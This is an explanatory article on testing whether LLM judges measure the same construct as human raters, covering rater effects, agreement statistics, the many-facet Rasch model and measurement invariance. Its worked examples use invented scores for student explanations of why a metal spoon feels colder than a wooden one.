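# Testing whether language-model judges measure the same construct as human raters

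## What it means for two raters to measure the same thing

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or label a text, an answer or a behaviour. Schools and testing companies use such judges on student writing, researchers use them to label data, and AI developers use them to grade the output of other models, mainly because expert grading is slow and expensive. Because the model takes over work that people used to do, its users mostly check it by comparing its scores with human ones. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) calls such a model a "virtual annotator".

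Even when a model's scores agree closely with human scores, the model may not be measuring what people measure. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and other properties that nobody can observe directly, gives reasons for this caution, most of which come from experience with human raters. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, traces the concern to an 1890 paper by F. Y. Edgeworth on the element of chance in competitive examinations.

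### From an explanation to a score

Suppose a science teacher asks why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room. A student writes, "Metal feels colder because it takes the heat out of your hand faster than wood does." The teacher gives the answer 6 out of 10 for scientific accuracy, because the mechanism is right but the student has not said that both spoons are at the same temperature. An LLM judge with the same instructions gives the same answer 4.

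The teacher and the model were both supposed to score the same construct, the property that the scores should reflect. Here that is the scientific accuracy of the explanation. A rubric, the written guide to what earns which score, connects the construct to the numbers. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) borrows a description of this chain from political science. A broad concept (understanding heat) leads to a specific definition (the explanation refers to the rate of heat flow and to equal temperatures), then to an indicator that scores the cases, and finally to the scores. The LLM judge is the indicator in this scheme, so replacing the teacher with a model changes the measuring instrument, even if the wording of the definition and the rubric stays the same.

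The model also arrives at its score differently from older scoring software, as *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) describes. A traditional essay-scoring engine computes features such as grammar and organisation, and its developers fit a statistical model that predicts human ratings from them, which builds in some agreement with human raters. A prompted language model has no such link to human ratings unless someone trains it further on them, so its agreement with people has to be tested.

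### Rater effects

A single two-point gap could have many causes. Some are random, such as a moment's inattention by the teacher. Others are rater effects, which are systematic patterns in scores that come from the rater and not from the thing rated.

Severity is a rater's tendency to give lower ratings than others give to the same cases, and leniency is the opposite. Eckes calls severity and leniency the most pervasive and damaging rater effect. If severity explains the judge's 4, the judge will also rate other explanations about two points lower than the teacher does.

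Scale compression means using a narrower range of scores than the reference raters do, so that weak work scores too high and strong work too low. Psychometricians call it central tendency when the scores cluster around the midpoint, and restriction of range when they cluster elsewhere. Compression would have little effect on the score for the spoon explanation, which is middling, and would mainly affect the scores for the worst and best answers in the class.

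Halo can occur only when a judge scores at least two criteria. Suppose the rubric also asks for a clarity score. A judge with halo forms a general impression, which makes its accuracy and clarity scores more alike than the work warrants. Students who understand a topic often write about it more clearly, so the two scores may legitimately go together to some degree, and halo is only the similarity beyond that.

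Drift is change in a rater's standards over time. A person may grow stricter during a long marking session. A hosted model's standards can also change because its provider can update or withdraw it without notice, as Chehbouni and colleagues point out. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore treats an automated rater as one more rater, whose agreement, severity and fairness have to be demonstrated. Severity can also vary at a single point in time with the item, the subgroup of writers or the scoring condition, which is called differential rater functioning.

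All of these can contribute to construct-irrelevant variance, meaning score differences caused by features outside the construct. If the judge takes marks off the accuracy score for spelling, part of the spread in accuracy scores reflects differences in spelling. Severity adds irrelevant variance when different raters mark different students, because some students get stricter raters by chance. When one model marks everyone equally strictly, its severity lowers all the scores without adding variance among the students. The ranking stays the same, but more students may fall below a pass mark.

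### What the agreement statistics register

Suppose the teacher and a strict judge each score five explanations of the spoon problem, the third of which is the sentence above. The teacher scores them 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the judge scores them 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

The usual statistic is Pearson's correlation, which is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations:

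$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2 \, \sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the human score for explanation $i$ and $m_i$ is the model's. The formula first subtracts each rater's mean. The teacher's mean is 6 and the judge's is 4, so both have deviations of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the correlation is 40/40 = 1. Spearman's correlation, which uses only ranks, is also 1. But the two never gave the same explanation the same score, and with a pass mark of 6, the teacher passes three students and the judge passes two.

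Quadratically weighted kappa compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement that chance alone would produce. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a,b} (a-b)^2 \, O_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b} (a-b)^2 \, E_{ab}}$$

$O_{ab}$ counts the cases to which one rater gave the score $a$ and the other the score $b$. $E_{ab}$ is the count to expect if the raters kept their overall score distributions but scored independently. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, showed that the tables are unnecessary and that squared differences and means are enough. Their result rearranges to

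$$\kappa = \frac{2\,s_{hm}}{s_h^2 + s_m^2 + (\bar h - \bar m)^2}$$

where $s_{hm}$ is the covariance and $s_h^2$ and $s_m^2$ are the variances (dividing by the number of cases). The difference in means now sits in the denominator, so a shift lowers kappa. For the strict judge it is 16/(8 + 8 + 4), or 0.80.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, starts from a split of each score into an overall mean, a part for the case, a part for the rater and a residual, as *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out. The absolute-agreement form is the share of total variance that belongs to the cases:

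$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{case}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The consistency form leaves the rater variance out of the denominator. For the teacher and the strict judge, the estimated variances are 10, 2 and 0, so agreement is 10/12, or 0.83, and consistency is 10/10, or 1. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that consistency is enough for picking the highest and lowest cases, but any use of a fixed cut-off needs absolute agreement. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists ten forms of the coefficient, so readers can't tell which one an unlabelled "ICC" refers to.

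Two more invented judges illustrate what kappa and the ICC do not establish. One uses a narrower range of the scale, and the other ranks two pairs of explanations in the opposite order.

| Rater | Scores for the five explanations | Mean minus teacher's | Standard deviation | Correlation | Kappa | ICC (agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | – | 2.83 | – | – | – |
| Strict judge | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | −2 | 2.83 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
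| Compressing judge | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Reordering judge | 4, 2, 6, 10, 8 | 0 | 2.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) follows a convention that counts a kappa of 0.80 as almost perfect agreement. All three judges reach that level, but each has a different fault. The correlation distinguishes the reordering judge from the other two, and telling those two apart requires the means and standard deviations.

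Kappa also depends on which cases people score. If the class had written only middling explanations, which the teacher scored 5, 5, 6, 7 and 7, the same strict judge would give 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5. The correlation would still be 1, but kappa would drop to 0.29. The squared penalty also assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is equal to the step from 8 to 9.

*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) points out that the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are all equal for yes-or-no labels, so reporting all three adds no evidence. Cohen's kappa, in the version for unordered labels, adds some information because it falls below the correlation when the judge says yes more or less often than the human. The difference can be tiny. In the paper's worked example, the human says yes to 50 of 100 cases and the judge to 60, but kappa is 0.40 and the correlation is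 0.41, so reporting the two yes rates is far more informative.

### Five ways in which scores can part

A constant shift is the mildest kind of divergence, because adding two points to every score from the strict judge reproduces the teacher's scores exactly. This correction works only if the shift stays constant and there are enough human-scored cases to estimate it. Uses that depend only on the order of the scores need no correction.

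Correcting for a different spread requires multiplication as well. In the table, doubling the compressing judge's distance from 6 restores the teacher's scores, but this works less well in real cases. A judge that gives whole numbers may give a 7 both where the teacher gave a 7 and where the teacher gave an 8, and multiplying can't separate those scores again. It also enlarges any random error in the scores.

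Shifts on particular items or groups can disappear from the overall figures. If a judge scores second-language writers two points too low and everyone else two points too high, in a class with equal numbers of each, the average difference from the teacher is zero. Correcting the scores would require a separate constant for each group, and someone would first have to suspect the problem. Tests of measurement invariance are partly meant to detect such problems, by checking whether scores relate to the construct in the same way regardless of which group of raters produced them. Lyu and Thompson (2026) describe a related problem in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*. If an evaluator only compares answers to the same question, the scores for each question can be shifted and stretched by different amounts without changing any comparison. They therefore distinguish ordinal validity (which answer is better)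 from cardinal validity (how good each one is) and aggregate validity (whether averages over tasks or occupations agree).

Scores are harder to repair when the judge merges two criteria. The teacher gives one explanation 9 for accuracy and 3 for clarity, and the judge gives it 6 for both. Comparing only the totals would show perfect agreement, but the student wouldn't learn from the judge's scores that the writing needs work. The teacher's scores also can't be recovered from the judge's, because two sixes don't indicate which criterion should have received the 9.

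Rescaling cannot fix a judge that orders the cases differently from the teacher. Any adjustment that keeps higher scores higher preserves the judge's order, so the reordering judge would still prefer the wrong explanation in two pairs. Either the judge is responding to a different construct, or the judge's or the teacher's scores are very noisy. Having the judge score the same explanations many times helps to tell these apart. If its average order moves towards the teacher's, much of the disagreement was noise in the judge's scores. If the two pairs stay swapped, the judge is consistently rewarding something that the teacher is not.

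The noise may equally come from the teacher. Under the classical assumption of independent errors, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two raters' reliabilities. A rater's reliability is the share of their score variance that is not random error. If a single teacher's scores have a reliability of 0.64, a flawless judge would correlate with them at only 0.80, the figure in the bottom row of the table. Lyu and Thompson note that errors averaging zero weaken correlations but add no expected bias to the mean, so the teacher's random errors would not explain a steady gap of two points over many explanations.

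### Reliability, validity and what the model replaces

A measurement is reliable if repeating it would give the same result. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, describes dependability, a closely related term, as "consistency, not correctness". A judge that gives the spoon explanation a 4 on ten runs out of ten is perfectly consistent, whether or not a 4 is defensible. Reliability coefficients, like kappa, depend on the cases being rated. For that reason, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) objects to treating a reliability coefficient as a property of the judge.

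Validity concerns whether the evidence supports what people conclude from the scores. Chehbouni and colleagues stress that it applies to an interpretation in a particular context, so evidence that a judge works for news summaries does not show that it works for science homework. Agreement with human raters is one kind of evidence. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues add expert review of scored responses at every score level, correlations with other tests, comparisons between subgroups, and study of how the scores affect people. For the spoon question, one could correct the spelling in an explanation and see whether its accuracy score changes.

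Such checks matter even when agreement is excellent, because raters can agree closely and still be wrong about the people they assess. Thomas Eckes describes this as an "agreement–accuracy paradox" in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009). If the better explanations in a class also happen to be longer, a judge that only counts words will rank them much as the teacher does, but it will also rank a long, mistaken explanation highly. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) observe in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that human raters may also be consistent but inaccurate if their judgments do not reflect the construct. Human scores are usually the best available reference for the construct, but they need examining too. The many-facet Rasch model does this by estimating the severity of every rater, human or machine, along with the quality of the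 work.

The evidence needed depends on what the model is replacing. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning, reports one ICC for a single human reviewer, whom the judge would replace, and another for the average of several reviewers, which serves as the reference. The second is normally higher. By the standard formula, averaging three raters who each have a reliability of 0.64 gives a reliability of about 0.84. A model can therefore be as reliable as a single reviewer and still be much less reliable than the average of several.

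A judge's faults also have a larger effect when it is the only scorer. If the strict judge is one of three raters, it lowers the average score by two thirds of a point, and the two human raters' scores provide evidence that it is strict. If it scores alone, it lowers every score by two points, and there are no other scores to reveal the error. Disagreements within a panel can also identify explanations for which the rubric allows more than one reasonable score. Running the same model ten times is not equivalent to using a panel of ten, because every run shares the same severity and misplaced preferences, and averaging removes only the random error.

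## The many-facet Rasch model and what it shows about a rater

Agreement statistics compare raters with each other, and most combine severity, compression and misordering in a single number. The many-facet Rasch model estimates the separate influences on each rating. Georg Rasch published the original model in 1960 for tests with right and wrong answers, where only the person's ability and the question's difficulty matter. In a chapter for the Council of Europe, Eckes credits John Michael Linacre with the first comprehensive account, in 1989, of a version with more "facets", meaning anything in the situation that systematically affects scores. Raters are the facet of most interest here. Linacre also wrote Facets, a program that many researchers use to fit the model.

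### The equation

Suppose the science teacher now scores the spoon explanations in three categories: 0 for wrong, 1 for partly right and 2 for right. For each step up the scale, the Rasch model gives the odds that a rater awards category $k$ and not the category just below it:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability of category $k$, $\theta_n$ is the standing of explanation $n$ on the construct, and $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of item $i$, which in a rubric is a criterion such as accuracy. The severity of rater $j$ is $\alpha_j$, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold between category $k-1$ and category $k$. $\theta_n$, $\delta_i$, $\alpha_j$ and $\tau_k$ are all in logits, the natural logarithms of odds. A value of 0 on the left side of the equation means that the two categories are equally likely, and a value of 1 means odds of about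 2.7 to 1 in favour of the higher one.

Suppose an explanation has a standing of 1, the item has a difficulty of 0, and the thresholds are −1 and +1. For a rater of severity 0, the log-odds of a score of 1 over a score of 0 are 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, and the log-odds of a 2 over a 1 are 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 then have weights of 1, $e^2$ (7.39) and $e^{2+0}$ (also 7.39), and dividing each weight by their total, 15.78, gives the probability of that score. For a rater of severity 1, the log-odds drop to 1 and −1, and the weights are 1, 2.72 and 1.

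| Rater's severity | Chance of a 0 | Chance of a 1 | Chance of a 2 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 1.00 |

One logit of severity lowers this explanation's score by 0.40 points on average. It would lower the score of an excellent explanation, with a standing of 4, by only about 0.08 points, because both raters would almost always give it a 2. A rater's severity can therefore be constant in logits even though the gap in points varies across the scale.

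### Severity on a common scale

The software looks for the parameter values that make the observed ratings most probable. Only differences between values affect the probabilities, so the analyst has to choose a zero point, usually the average severity. A severity of 0 then means "as strict as the average rater in this panel", which is not necessarily the right standard. Sunkavalli instead put the zero at the human scores, so each LLM judge's severity was its distance from them.

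Raters don't all have to score the same cases, as long as overlapping assignments connect them. The Council of Europe chapter works through an example from a German language examination, in which 18 trained raters scored essays by 307 examinees on three criteria, with two raters for each essay. One of the 18 also scored two essays from every other rater's pile to link them all. If people scored one set of essays and LLM judges scored a completely separate set, no analysis could distinguish strict judges from weak essays.

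Severity among these trained raters spanned 4.64 logits, almost a third of the spread among the examinees. The harshest rater's scores averaged 1.23 points lower than the most lenient rater's, on a scale from 2 to 5. The chapter corrects for this with a "fair average", the score expected from a rater of average severity. One examinee had the two harshest raters and averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4, but the fair average was 4.84, or level 5. The correction would change the level of 53 examinees, about one in six. The two harshest raters also had the second-highest rate of exact agreement among the 14 pairs compared, largely because they were both strict.

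Papers differ on what a higher "severity" value means. In the equation above, it always means lower ratings. For essays, that is strictness in the ordinary sense. But *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) covers ratings of how hateful online comments are, so a "severe" rater there is slow to call a comment hateful, and a content moderator would probably call that rater lenient. Similarly, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues analysed five people's ratings of harm in chatbot conversations, and the most severe rater found almost no harm. Signs can even change within a paper. Sunkavalli's higher logits mean a stricter judge, but in the table of changes between model versions, which is in points, a positive number means that the newer version is more lenient. Readers need to check what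 a high rating stands for and whether severity enters the equation with a minus sign.

Separation reliability is another number that is easy to misread. It is the share of the variance in a set of estimates that is not estimation error:

$$R = \frac{\text{observed variance} - \text{average error variance}}{\text{observed variance}}$$

A high separation reliability is desirable for the cases, because it means that the ratings distinguish better work from worse, but for the raters it means that they reliably differ in severity. The German examination's raters had a separation reliability of .98, which the chapter treats as evidence of marked differences between them. Someone who mistook this figure for inter-rater reliability would wrongly conclude that the raters closely agreed.

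### Infit and outfit

Once the software has estimated all the values, every rating has an expected score $e$ and a variance $w$ around it. The difference between the observed rating $x$ and $e$ is the residual, and dividing it by the square root of $w$ gives the standardised residual $z$. Two averages of $z^2$ describe how well a rater's scores match the Rasch model:

$$\text{outfit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum z^2 \qquad\qquad \text{infit} = \frac{\sum w z^2}{\sum w}$$

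Infit and outfit both have an expected value of 1. Outfit counts all $N$ ratings equally, so one very unexpected score can dominate it. Infit gives more weight to ratings where the outcome was uncertain. Suppose a rater of severity 0 scores nine explanations with a standing of 1, and their squared standardised residuals average 1. The rater then gives a score of 1 to the excellent explanation with a standing of 4, where the expected score is 1.95 and the variance is very small. That rating has a $z^2$ of about 19.5, which raises the rater's outfit to 2.85 but the infit to only 1.26.

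Values above 1 mean that the ratings are more erratic than expected, and values below 1 mean that they are more predictable. Under Linacre's rule of thumb, which the Council of Europe chapter reports, values from 0.5 to 1.5 are useful for measurement. Other researchers prefer about 0.7 to 1.3, especially when much depends on the scores.

A low infit value often does not mean that the rater is good. The Rasch model assumes local independence, meaning that one rating carries no further information about another once standing, difficulty and severity are accounted for. In an essay study with twelve LLM judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, Sunkavalli obtained infit values from .11 to .78 and took them as a sign that this assumption had failed badly. Each judge had scored five criteria in a single response, so the five scores were not independent evidence. Sunkavalli therefore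 used the Rasch model only descriptively and checked every conclusion about severity against the plain averages.

Infit is also poor at detecting scale compression. Jin and Eckes, in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, simulated raters who overused the middle categories to different degrees and checked which statistics ranked them correctly. Infit gave inconsistent results and was misleading when the criteria differed widely in difficulty. This happens because infit depends on how much variation the Rasch model expects. In an example they take from earlier work, a rater gives the same middling score on ten criteria of very different difficulty. The model expects the scores to vary a lot, so infit rises above 1. If the criteria were equally difficult, the same scores would push infit below 1.

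The correlation between a rater's residuals and the expected scores did much better, because compression makes it negative. In the earlier example, the compressing judge gave 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 where the teacher gave 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If the teacher's scores were the expected scores, the judge's residuals would be 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and their correlation with the expected scores would be −1.

### Thresholds, interactions and halo

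With thresholds of −1 and +1, a score of 1 is most likely for any explanation whose standing is between those values, and its probability peaks at 58 percent. If the first threshold is instead +1 and the second is −1, the probability of a 1 never exceeds 16 percent, and raters mostly give a 0 or a 2. Psychometricians call such thresholds disordered and usually remedy them by merging or rewording categories.

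Raters can agree closely even when their thresholds are disordered. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rate comments using a ten-item questionnaire. The thresholds for the item about violence were disordered, although the models agreed fairly well on it, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected agreement coefficient) of .758. This finding needs careful interpretation because, as the Council of Europe chapter points out, the Rasch model does not mathematically require ordered thresholds. Disorder shows that raters rarely use a category where it should be most likely, but the reason has to be investigated separately. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, forced the thresholds into order when they fitted their models, so their analysis could not detect disorder.

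The basic equation gives each rater one severity for all items. To test this assumption, analysts subtract an interaction term, $\varphi_{ij}$, for each combination of item and rater. A judge with a severity of 0 and an interaction of +1 on clarity would be as strict as the average rater overall but one logit stricter on clarity. The expected clarity score for the explanation with a standing of 1 would then fall from 1.40 to 1.00. The same kind of term can represent a rater's extra strictness towards a group of writers.

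In the German examination, 10 of the 54 rater-criterion combinations had interactions at least twice their standard error, while chance alone would produce about three. Interactions between raters and individual examinees were much harder to establish. One rater appeared to overrate an examinee by 3.57 logits, which is a very large amount, but the estimate came from only three ratings and was not statistically significant at the usual level. For stable estimates, Linacre suggests at least 30 ratings for each rater or item and at least 10 for each category. Each interaction added to the model leaves fewer ratings per estimate.

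The equation has no term for halo, so analysts look for it in the residuals. When a judge scores each criterion on its merits, the residual for accuracy doesn't help predict the residual for clarity. A general impression of an explanation tends to raise or lower both, so the residuals correlate over many explanations. Sunkavalli measures halo as the average of these correlations over all pairs of criteria. Residuals have to roughly cancel out, which pushes their correlations slightly below zero, so zero is not always the right baseline. Niu and colleagues therefore cite a guideline that flags pairs of items whose correlation is about 0.2 above the average.

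Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, discuss two limits of such methods. First, true halo, which is legitimate overlap between criteria, is hard to separate from illusory halo, which comes from a rater's judgment. Second, if the same feature of the work sways every rater, the Rasch model will tend to count the shared halo as part of each case's standing, which leaves little of it in the residuals.

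Eckes and Jin tried a newer model that separates raters who distinguish between the criteria from raters who treat them all as a single general criterion. In simulations by its developers, the model classified over 99 percent of raters correctly. On two sets of real essay ratings, it fitted no better than the ordinary Rasch model, although it flagged three of the twelve raters in the second set as possible cases of halo.

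### Fitting people and judges together or apart

A study with both human raters and LLM judges can calibrate them in three ways, and the choice can change the results.

Joint calibration analyzes all the ratings together and estimates every rater's severity on the same scale, so an LLM judge can be compared directly with a teacher. The drawback is that each case's estimated standing also depends on all the raters. LLM judges are so cheap that they often outnumber the human raters, and their ratings can then dominate that estimate.

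Suppose two teachers and twelve judges, all equally severe overall, score explanations on the ten-point scale, but the judges all reward length. A long, muddled explanation gets 4 from both teachers and 7 from all the judges, averaging 6.57. A short, correct one gets 7 from the teachers and 4 from the judges, averaging 4.43. The judges are within half a point of the average on both, while the teachers are more than two and a half points below it on the long explanation and above it on the short one. The Rasch model works in logits rather than simple averages, but its estimated standings also come to include length, which makes the teachers look erratic.

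The teachers would also appear to have halo. If the judges reward length on both accuracy and clarity, the teachers' residuals on the two criteria will be correlated, even if the teachers scored each one separately. This may partly explain why Sunkavalli's comparison of halo in people and judges reversed when the calibration changed. The same human raters' residual correlations were .00–.26 when those raters were fitted alone and .36–.59 when they were fitted with eleven judges. Sunkavalli reports that the values depend heavily on the calibration but does not attribute the change to the number of judges.

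Shared errors also inflate reliability, which Niu and colleagues note is a general consequence of violating local independence. Suppose the true quality of the explanations has a variance of 1, an error common to all the judges has a variance of 0.5, and each judge's own random error has a variance of 1. Averaging 16 judges reduces the random variance to 1/16, or 0.0625, but does not reduce the common error, so the total variance of the averages is 1.5625. An analysis that assumes independent judges will count the common error as real differences between explanations and report a reliability of 1.5/1.5625, or .96. The share that reflects true quality is only 1/1.5625, or .64. With more judges of the same kind, the reported reliability would approach 1, but the true share would rise no higher than .67.

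Anchoring prevents the judges from moving the scale, however many there are. The analyst first fits the human ratings alone, then fixes the standings and item difficulties at those values and estimates only the judges' parameters. Sachdeva and Boudol used this design to compare language models with human raters, estimating only the models' severities and the thresholds.

The analyst chooses how much to fix. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) applies anchoring to models that answer survey questions instead of rating other people's work. Its main analysis fixes both the item difficulties and the thresholds at the human values, and a variant keeps the human thresholds but re-estimates the difficulties. The more parameters the analyst fixes, the more of any difference between people and models appears as misfit. Anchoring also builds the human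 raters' errors into the scale. For example, if the teachers were wrongly swayed by length, judges that ignored length would fit badly.

Separate calibration means fitting the model to the human ratings and the judges' ratings in two unconnected analyses, then comparing results such as the order of the items, the distances between them and the standings of the cases. Neither group can distort the other's scale, so this is the best design for testing whether judges on their own would produce the same scale as people. The two scales have different zero points, though, so a severity of 0.5 on one can't be compared with 0.5 on the other. Sachdeva and Boudol shifted the human scale so that one item, on the comment's sentiment, had the same difficulty on both. This aligns the scales' zero points but not their units, which can differ because a more consistent group of raters produces estimates that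 are further apart in logits, even if both groups have the same idea of the construct.

Anchoring is usually the safest of the three for measuring how strict a judge is by human standards, provided that enough people have scored the anchor cases. When a study reports a joint calibration, it also helps to fit the human ratings alone. If the human raters look consistent in one analysis and erratic in the other, the difference comes from including the model judges, since the human ratings are the same in both.

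### Misfit as information, and the case for a freer model

When two raters score the same explanation on the same item, subtracting one rater's equation from the other's cancels the standing, the difficulty and the threshold, leaving only the difference between the two severities. A judge that is one logit stricter than the teacher is therefore one logit stricter on every explanation. Rasch researchers call this property invariance or specific objectivity, and the Council of Europe chapter describes it as the main advantage of Rasch models over competing models.

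The property holds only if the ratings fit the model. Rasch researchers therefore keep the model fixed and, as Sachdeva and Boudol explain, treat poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the construct. For example, if a judge compresses the scale, a single number can't describe how strict it is, and the misfit is a reason not to report one. The next step would be to find out whether the misfit comes from the items, the raters or the construct, and perhaps to rewrite the rubric or drop the judge.

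Other researchers in item response theory, the wider family of such models, prefer to describe the difference. They give each rater a discrimination, $a_j$, which says how strongly the rater's scores respond to the standing of the work. In one simple form:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = a_j\,(\theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k)$$

Several models of this family, including the graded response model, can give raters different discriminations. This is useful because raters plausibly do differ in how strongly they respond to quality. A judge that responds weakly still provides some information, which these models can use while giving it less weight.

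However, the subtraction no longer works, because the gap between two raters now depends on which explanation they are scoring, so "stricter" has no general meaning. Points from different raters also stop counting equally, because a rater with high discrimination has more influence on the estimated standings. This is a particular risk in a joint calibration with many similar judges, because raters who follow the majority will get high discriminations. If the majority rewards length, the two teachers who don't will get low discriminations and lose what little influence they had.

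Jin and Eckes use a model that lies between the two positions. It multiplies only the thresholds by a number specific to each rater. When that number is 2, the thresholds in the worked example move from −1 and +1 to −2 and +2, and the rater puts more explanations in the middle category. Explanations with standings of −1 and +1 would have expected scores of 0.78 and 1.22, compared with 0.60 and 1.40 from an ordinary rater. The model thus captures compression, while each rater's points still count equally towards a case's standing. In an earlier study with real examinations, correcting for this tendency moved examinees by about five ranks on average in writing and three in speaking, although the estimates with and without the correction correlated highly. Eckes also wrote the Council of Europe chapter, so the two approaches do not come from rival groups of researchers.

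For LLM judges, starting with the stricter approach seems better because it shows compression and uneven severity as misfit, before any extra parameter accounts for them. If the misfit is stable and understandable, a freer model can then measure it.

### What good fit leaves open

Fit statistics compare each rater's scores with the scores the model predicts from all the ratings. If twelve judges only counted words, like the judge described earlier, and each made small random errors, their ratings could fit a single dimension almost perfectly. That dimension would be length, but the infit and outfit values would not show this.

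Acceptable fit for every rater does not establish that there is only one dimension, since a rater can apply several unrelated criteria consistently. In the study by Niu and colleagues, five people rated 100 chatbot conversations on six safety items, such as bias and misinformation. All five raters had infit values between 0.89 and 1.16, but the researchers concluded from patterns in the residuals that the six items were measuring several different things. Their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. The largest pattern accounted for 27 percent of the residual variance, which for six items is an eigenvalue of about 1.6, and they themselves cite a guideline that treats values under 2.0 as compatible with a single dimension.

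Two groups of raters can each fit the Rasch model well and still measure different things. Cong and colleagues fitted one Rasch model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 news summaries and another to ratings of the same summaries by 17 open-weight language models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. Both analyses passed the usual checks, and the separation reliability for the summaries was .859 with the human raters and .948 with the language models. If both groups had been measuring the same quality with independent errors, their estimates should have correlated at about .90, but the correlation was .372.

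The models' higher reliability does not make them the better instrument either, because reliability rises with the number of raters. By the standard formula, 17 raters as consistent as the eight people would have reached about .93. Some of the mismatch arose because the human panel mixed experts with crowd workers and the model panel included very small models. The rank correlation rose to .69 when the comparison included only the three experts and the seven largest models.

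## Tests of measurement invariance between human and model ratings

Rasch analyses of human ratings and of LLM ratings can each look sound even when the two sets of ratings barely agree, as happened with the news summaries. Factor analysis allows a more direct test. It treats scores on several criteria as signs of an unobserved construct, so analysts can check whether the scores relate to that construct in the same way for people and for an LLM judge.

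For explanation $n$, criterion $i$ and source $s$ (people or the judge), the factor model is

$$x_{ni}^{(s)} = \nu_i^{(s)} + \lambda_i^{(s)}\,\theta_n + \varepsilon_{ni}^{(s)}$$

The intercept $\nu$ is the expected score of an explanation whose standing $\theta$ is 0. The loading $\lambda$ is how many points the expected score rises per unit of standing, and $\varepsilon$ is error. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) defines complete invariance as having the same distribution of scores at a given standing in every group. For raters, this means that two equally good explanations have the same probability of receiving each score, whether a human or a model rates them.

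Suppose people's accuracy scores have an intercept of 0 and a loading of 1, and the judge's have an intercept of −0.5 and a loading of 0.6.

| Standing of the explanation | Expected human score | Expected judge score | Judge minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.25 | −1.25 | −1.25 | 0 |
| −1 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| +1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

Without error, the judge's score is always 0.6 times the human score minus 0.5, so the two correlate perfectly. But the judge is slightly stricter than people on weak explanations, much stricter on good ones, and more lenient when the human score is below −1.25.

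### The levels of invariance

Analysts usually test for invariance in steps. At each step they force more of the parameters to be equal and check whether the fit gets clearly worse.

| Level | What must be equal | What it licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors and which criteria belong to each | Speaking of the same set of factors in both sources |
| Metric, or weak | Also the loadings | Comparing variances and the sizes of differences between cases |
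| Scalar, or strong | Also the intercepts | Comparing average levels |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Treating the criterion scores as equally precise |

Human and model ratings can pass a test of configural invariance without measuring the same construct. This happens if teachers' accuracy and clarity scores both depend on a single factor, quality, and a judge's both depend on length. The scores pass the test because each source has one factor with two criteria. Baghaei, Strietholt and Christiansen (2026) write in *A large-scale empirical investigation of measurement invariance decisions* that configural invariance guarantees that a scale measures the same construct in every group, which is too strong a claim for raters.

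The metric and scalar tests detect only differences that vary from criterion to criterion, so they can also miss uniform severity and compression. A factor has no natural zero or unit, so the analyst has to set them. Suppose the judge above has an intercept of −0.5 and a loading of 0.6 on every criterion. Its scores would be indistinguishable from those of a rater with intercepts of 0 and loadings of 1 who marked a weaker and more uniform class, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The judge would pass both tests. In a survey of two countries, different factor means are a finding about the countries, but here the explanations are identical, so the −0.5 is the judge's severity and the 0.6 is its compression. Anyone comparing raters therefore has to check the factor means and variances too.

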